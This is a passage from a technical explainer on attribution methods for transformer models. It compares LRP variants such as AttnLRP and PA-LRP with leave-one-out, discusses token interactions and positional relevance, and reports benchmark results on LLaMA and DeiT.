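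Arguably, LRP should not be treated as a substitute at all. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which formal properties one prefers. CP-LRP and leave-one-out measure different things, since CP-LRP holds attention fixed and leave-one-out lets it change. Both approaches to attention remain in use, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists AttnLRP alongside recent methods that hold the weights fixed. Different purposes can explain why CP-LRP and leave-one-out disagree, but not why AttnLRP gives two answers for 2 × 3 × 4.

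### Why one number per token is not enough

The three cases in the table differ in how the words interact. For two words, the interaction is

$$I=f(\text{both})-f(\text{first only})-f(\text{second only})+f(\text{neither})$$

Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither of two words present and 1 with both. Their interaction is the output with both words minus the sum of the outputs with each word alone. It is −1 if either word is enough, +1 if both are necessary and 0 if each adds half. The interaction is a property of the pair, so dividing relevance between the two words cannot represent it. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

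An earlier paper with the same lead author, You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, derives a lower bound on the resulting error. A perfect set of scores would predict the effect of removing any group of features, by adding up the scores in that group. In the example of 2 × 3 × 4, removing any one, two or three factors lowers the output by 24. There are seven such groups, and the total error over all seven is:

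| Scores for 2, 3 and 4 | Total error |
|---|---|
| 24, 24, 24 (leave-one-out) | 120 |
| 6, 6, 12 or 12, 6, 6 (AttnLRP) | 72 |
| 8, 8, 8 (equal thirds) | 72 |
| 12, 12, 12 (the best possible) | 48 |

Leave-one-out is exactly right about single factors but badly wrong about larger groups. AttnLRP's two answers are equally inaccurate by this measure. Merging the operations would remove the dependence on order but would not reduce the error.

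*Sum-of-Parts* calculates the minimum error for products of 2 to 20 features and conjectures that it grows exponentially with the number of features. But each extra feature doubles the number of groups to test, while the total error grows by a factor of about 1.94 according to the fitted curve, so the average error per group does not increase.

Scoring groups of features instead of single features can remove the error completely. The product needs only one group, with a score of 24 that is lost when any member is removed. A sum of several such products needs at most one group per product. Finding the right groups in a real model is difficult.

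In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that transformers without position information can't represent additive models, apart from trivial cases. An additive model gives every token a fixed weight and sums the weights, so "perfect perfect" scores twice as far from the baseline as "perfect". Transformers can't reproduce this because attention takes a weighted average, and averaging two identical vectors gives the same vector. The researchers also trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial data with an additive pattern. When they repeated "perfect" several times, the outputs remained almost constant.

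This does not make additive scores useless for a single text, since they only have to describe the model's behaviour near that text. But it is a reason to consider a different form of explanation. Leemann and colleagues propose two scores per token, a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$:

$$F=\sum_i\alpha_iv_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_je^{s_j}}$$

A token's value is its effect when it stands alone, and its importance determines how much it counts beside other tokens. If "dreadful" and "awful" both have a value of −2, their average is −2, and it stays −2 if either word is removed. The formula can therefore represent cases where either of two words is enough on its own. In tests that removed up to ten random tokens from a text, the formula predicted the model's output with up to 70 per cent less error than the next best method.

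Two scores still can't express every interaction. A weighted average never exceeds the largest value being averaged, so if "not" and "bad" both have negative values, the formula can't make "not bad" positive.

### Relevance that belongs to a position

Bakish and colleagues argue that LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to position, and so overlook information such as the word order that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer that adds a position vector to each patch, position accounted for 9 to 22 per cent of the total relevance.

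PA-LRP treats each input as a token together with its position. Where a model adds a position vector to the embedding, the epsilon rule divides the relevance between the two. In Llama models, PA-LRP treats the rotation of queries and keys as one factor of a product, so half of the relevance that reaches a rotated query or key goes to the rotation in that layer. The method then adds up the positive relevance of the token and of its position in every layer, and discards the negative relevance.

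The researchers compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP, whose rules it uses for everything except position. The table shows the results for LLaMA 2-7B on IMDB reviews, from one test that adds tokens in order of relevance and one that removes them. A higher activation score and a lower error are better:

| Method | Adding: activation | Adding: error | Removing: activation | Removing: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
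| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without separate positive sums for each layer | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

Positional relevance alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP, so it contains useful information. But the improvement from combining the two depends on how PA-LRP adds them up. Without the separate positive sums, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. Applying the same positive-only sum to AttnLRP would show how much of the gain comes from position.

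The gains were smaller on LLaMA 3-8B, where the activation score for adding tokens rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. On DeiT, PA-LRP's maps matched the outlines of objects slightly better for all three model sizes, but PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons when the researchers removed the most relevant patches first.

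The proof that PA-LRP conserves relevance in models like Llama assumes that the underlying rules conserve it too, but under AttnLRP's softmax rule a constant term can absorb some of the relevance. Discarding negative relevance also breaks conservation, and it hides any position that counted against the output.

Bakish and colleagues also construct a model in which only position matters, to show that existing rules give every token a score of zero. Their calculation leaves out the softmax. With the softmax, the attention weights would sum to one, and because all the value vectors in the example are identical, the output would not depend on position, so zero would be the right score.

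PA-LRP's final map combines content and position in one number, so a high score for "dog" does not show whether the word or its place in the sentence mattered. The separate positional scores could show this, but the experiments only mask or remove parts of the input, or compare maps with object outlines. A more direct test would be to swap "dog" and "man" and check whether the positional scores predict the change in the output.
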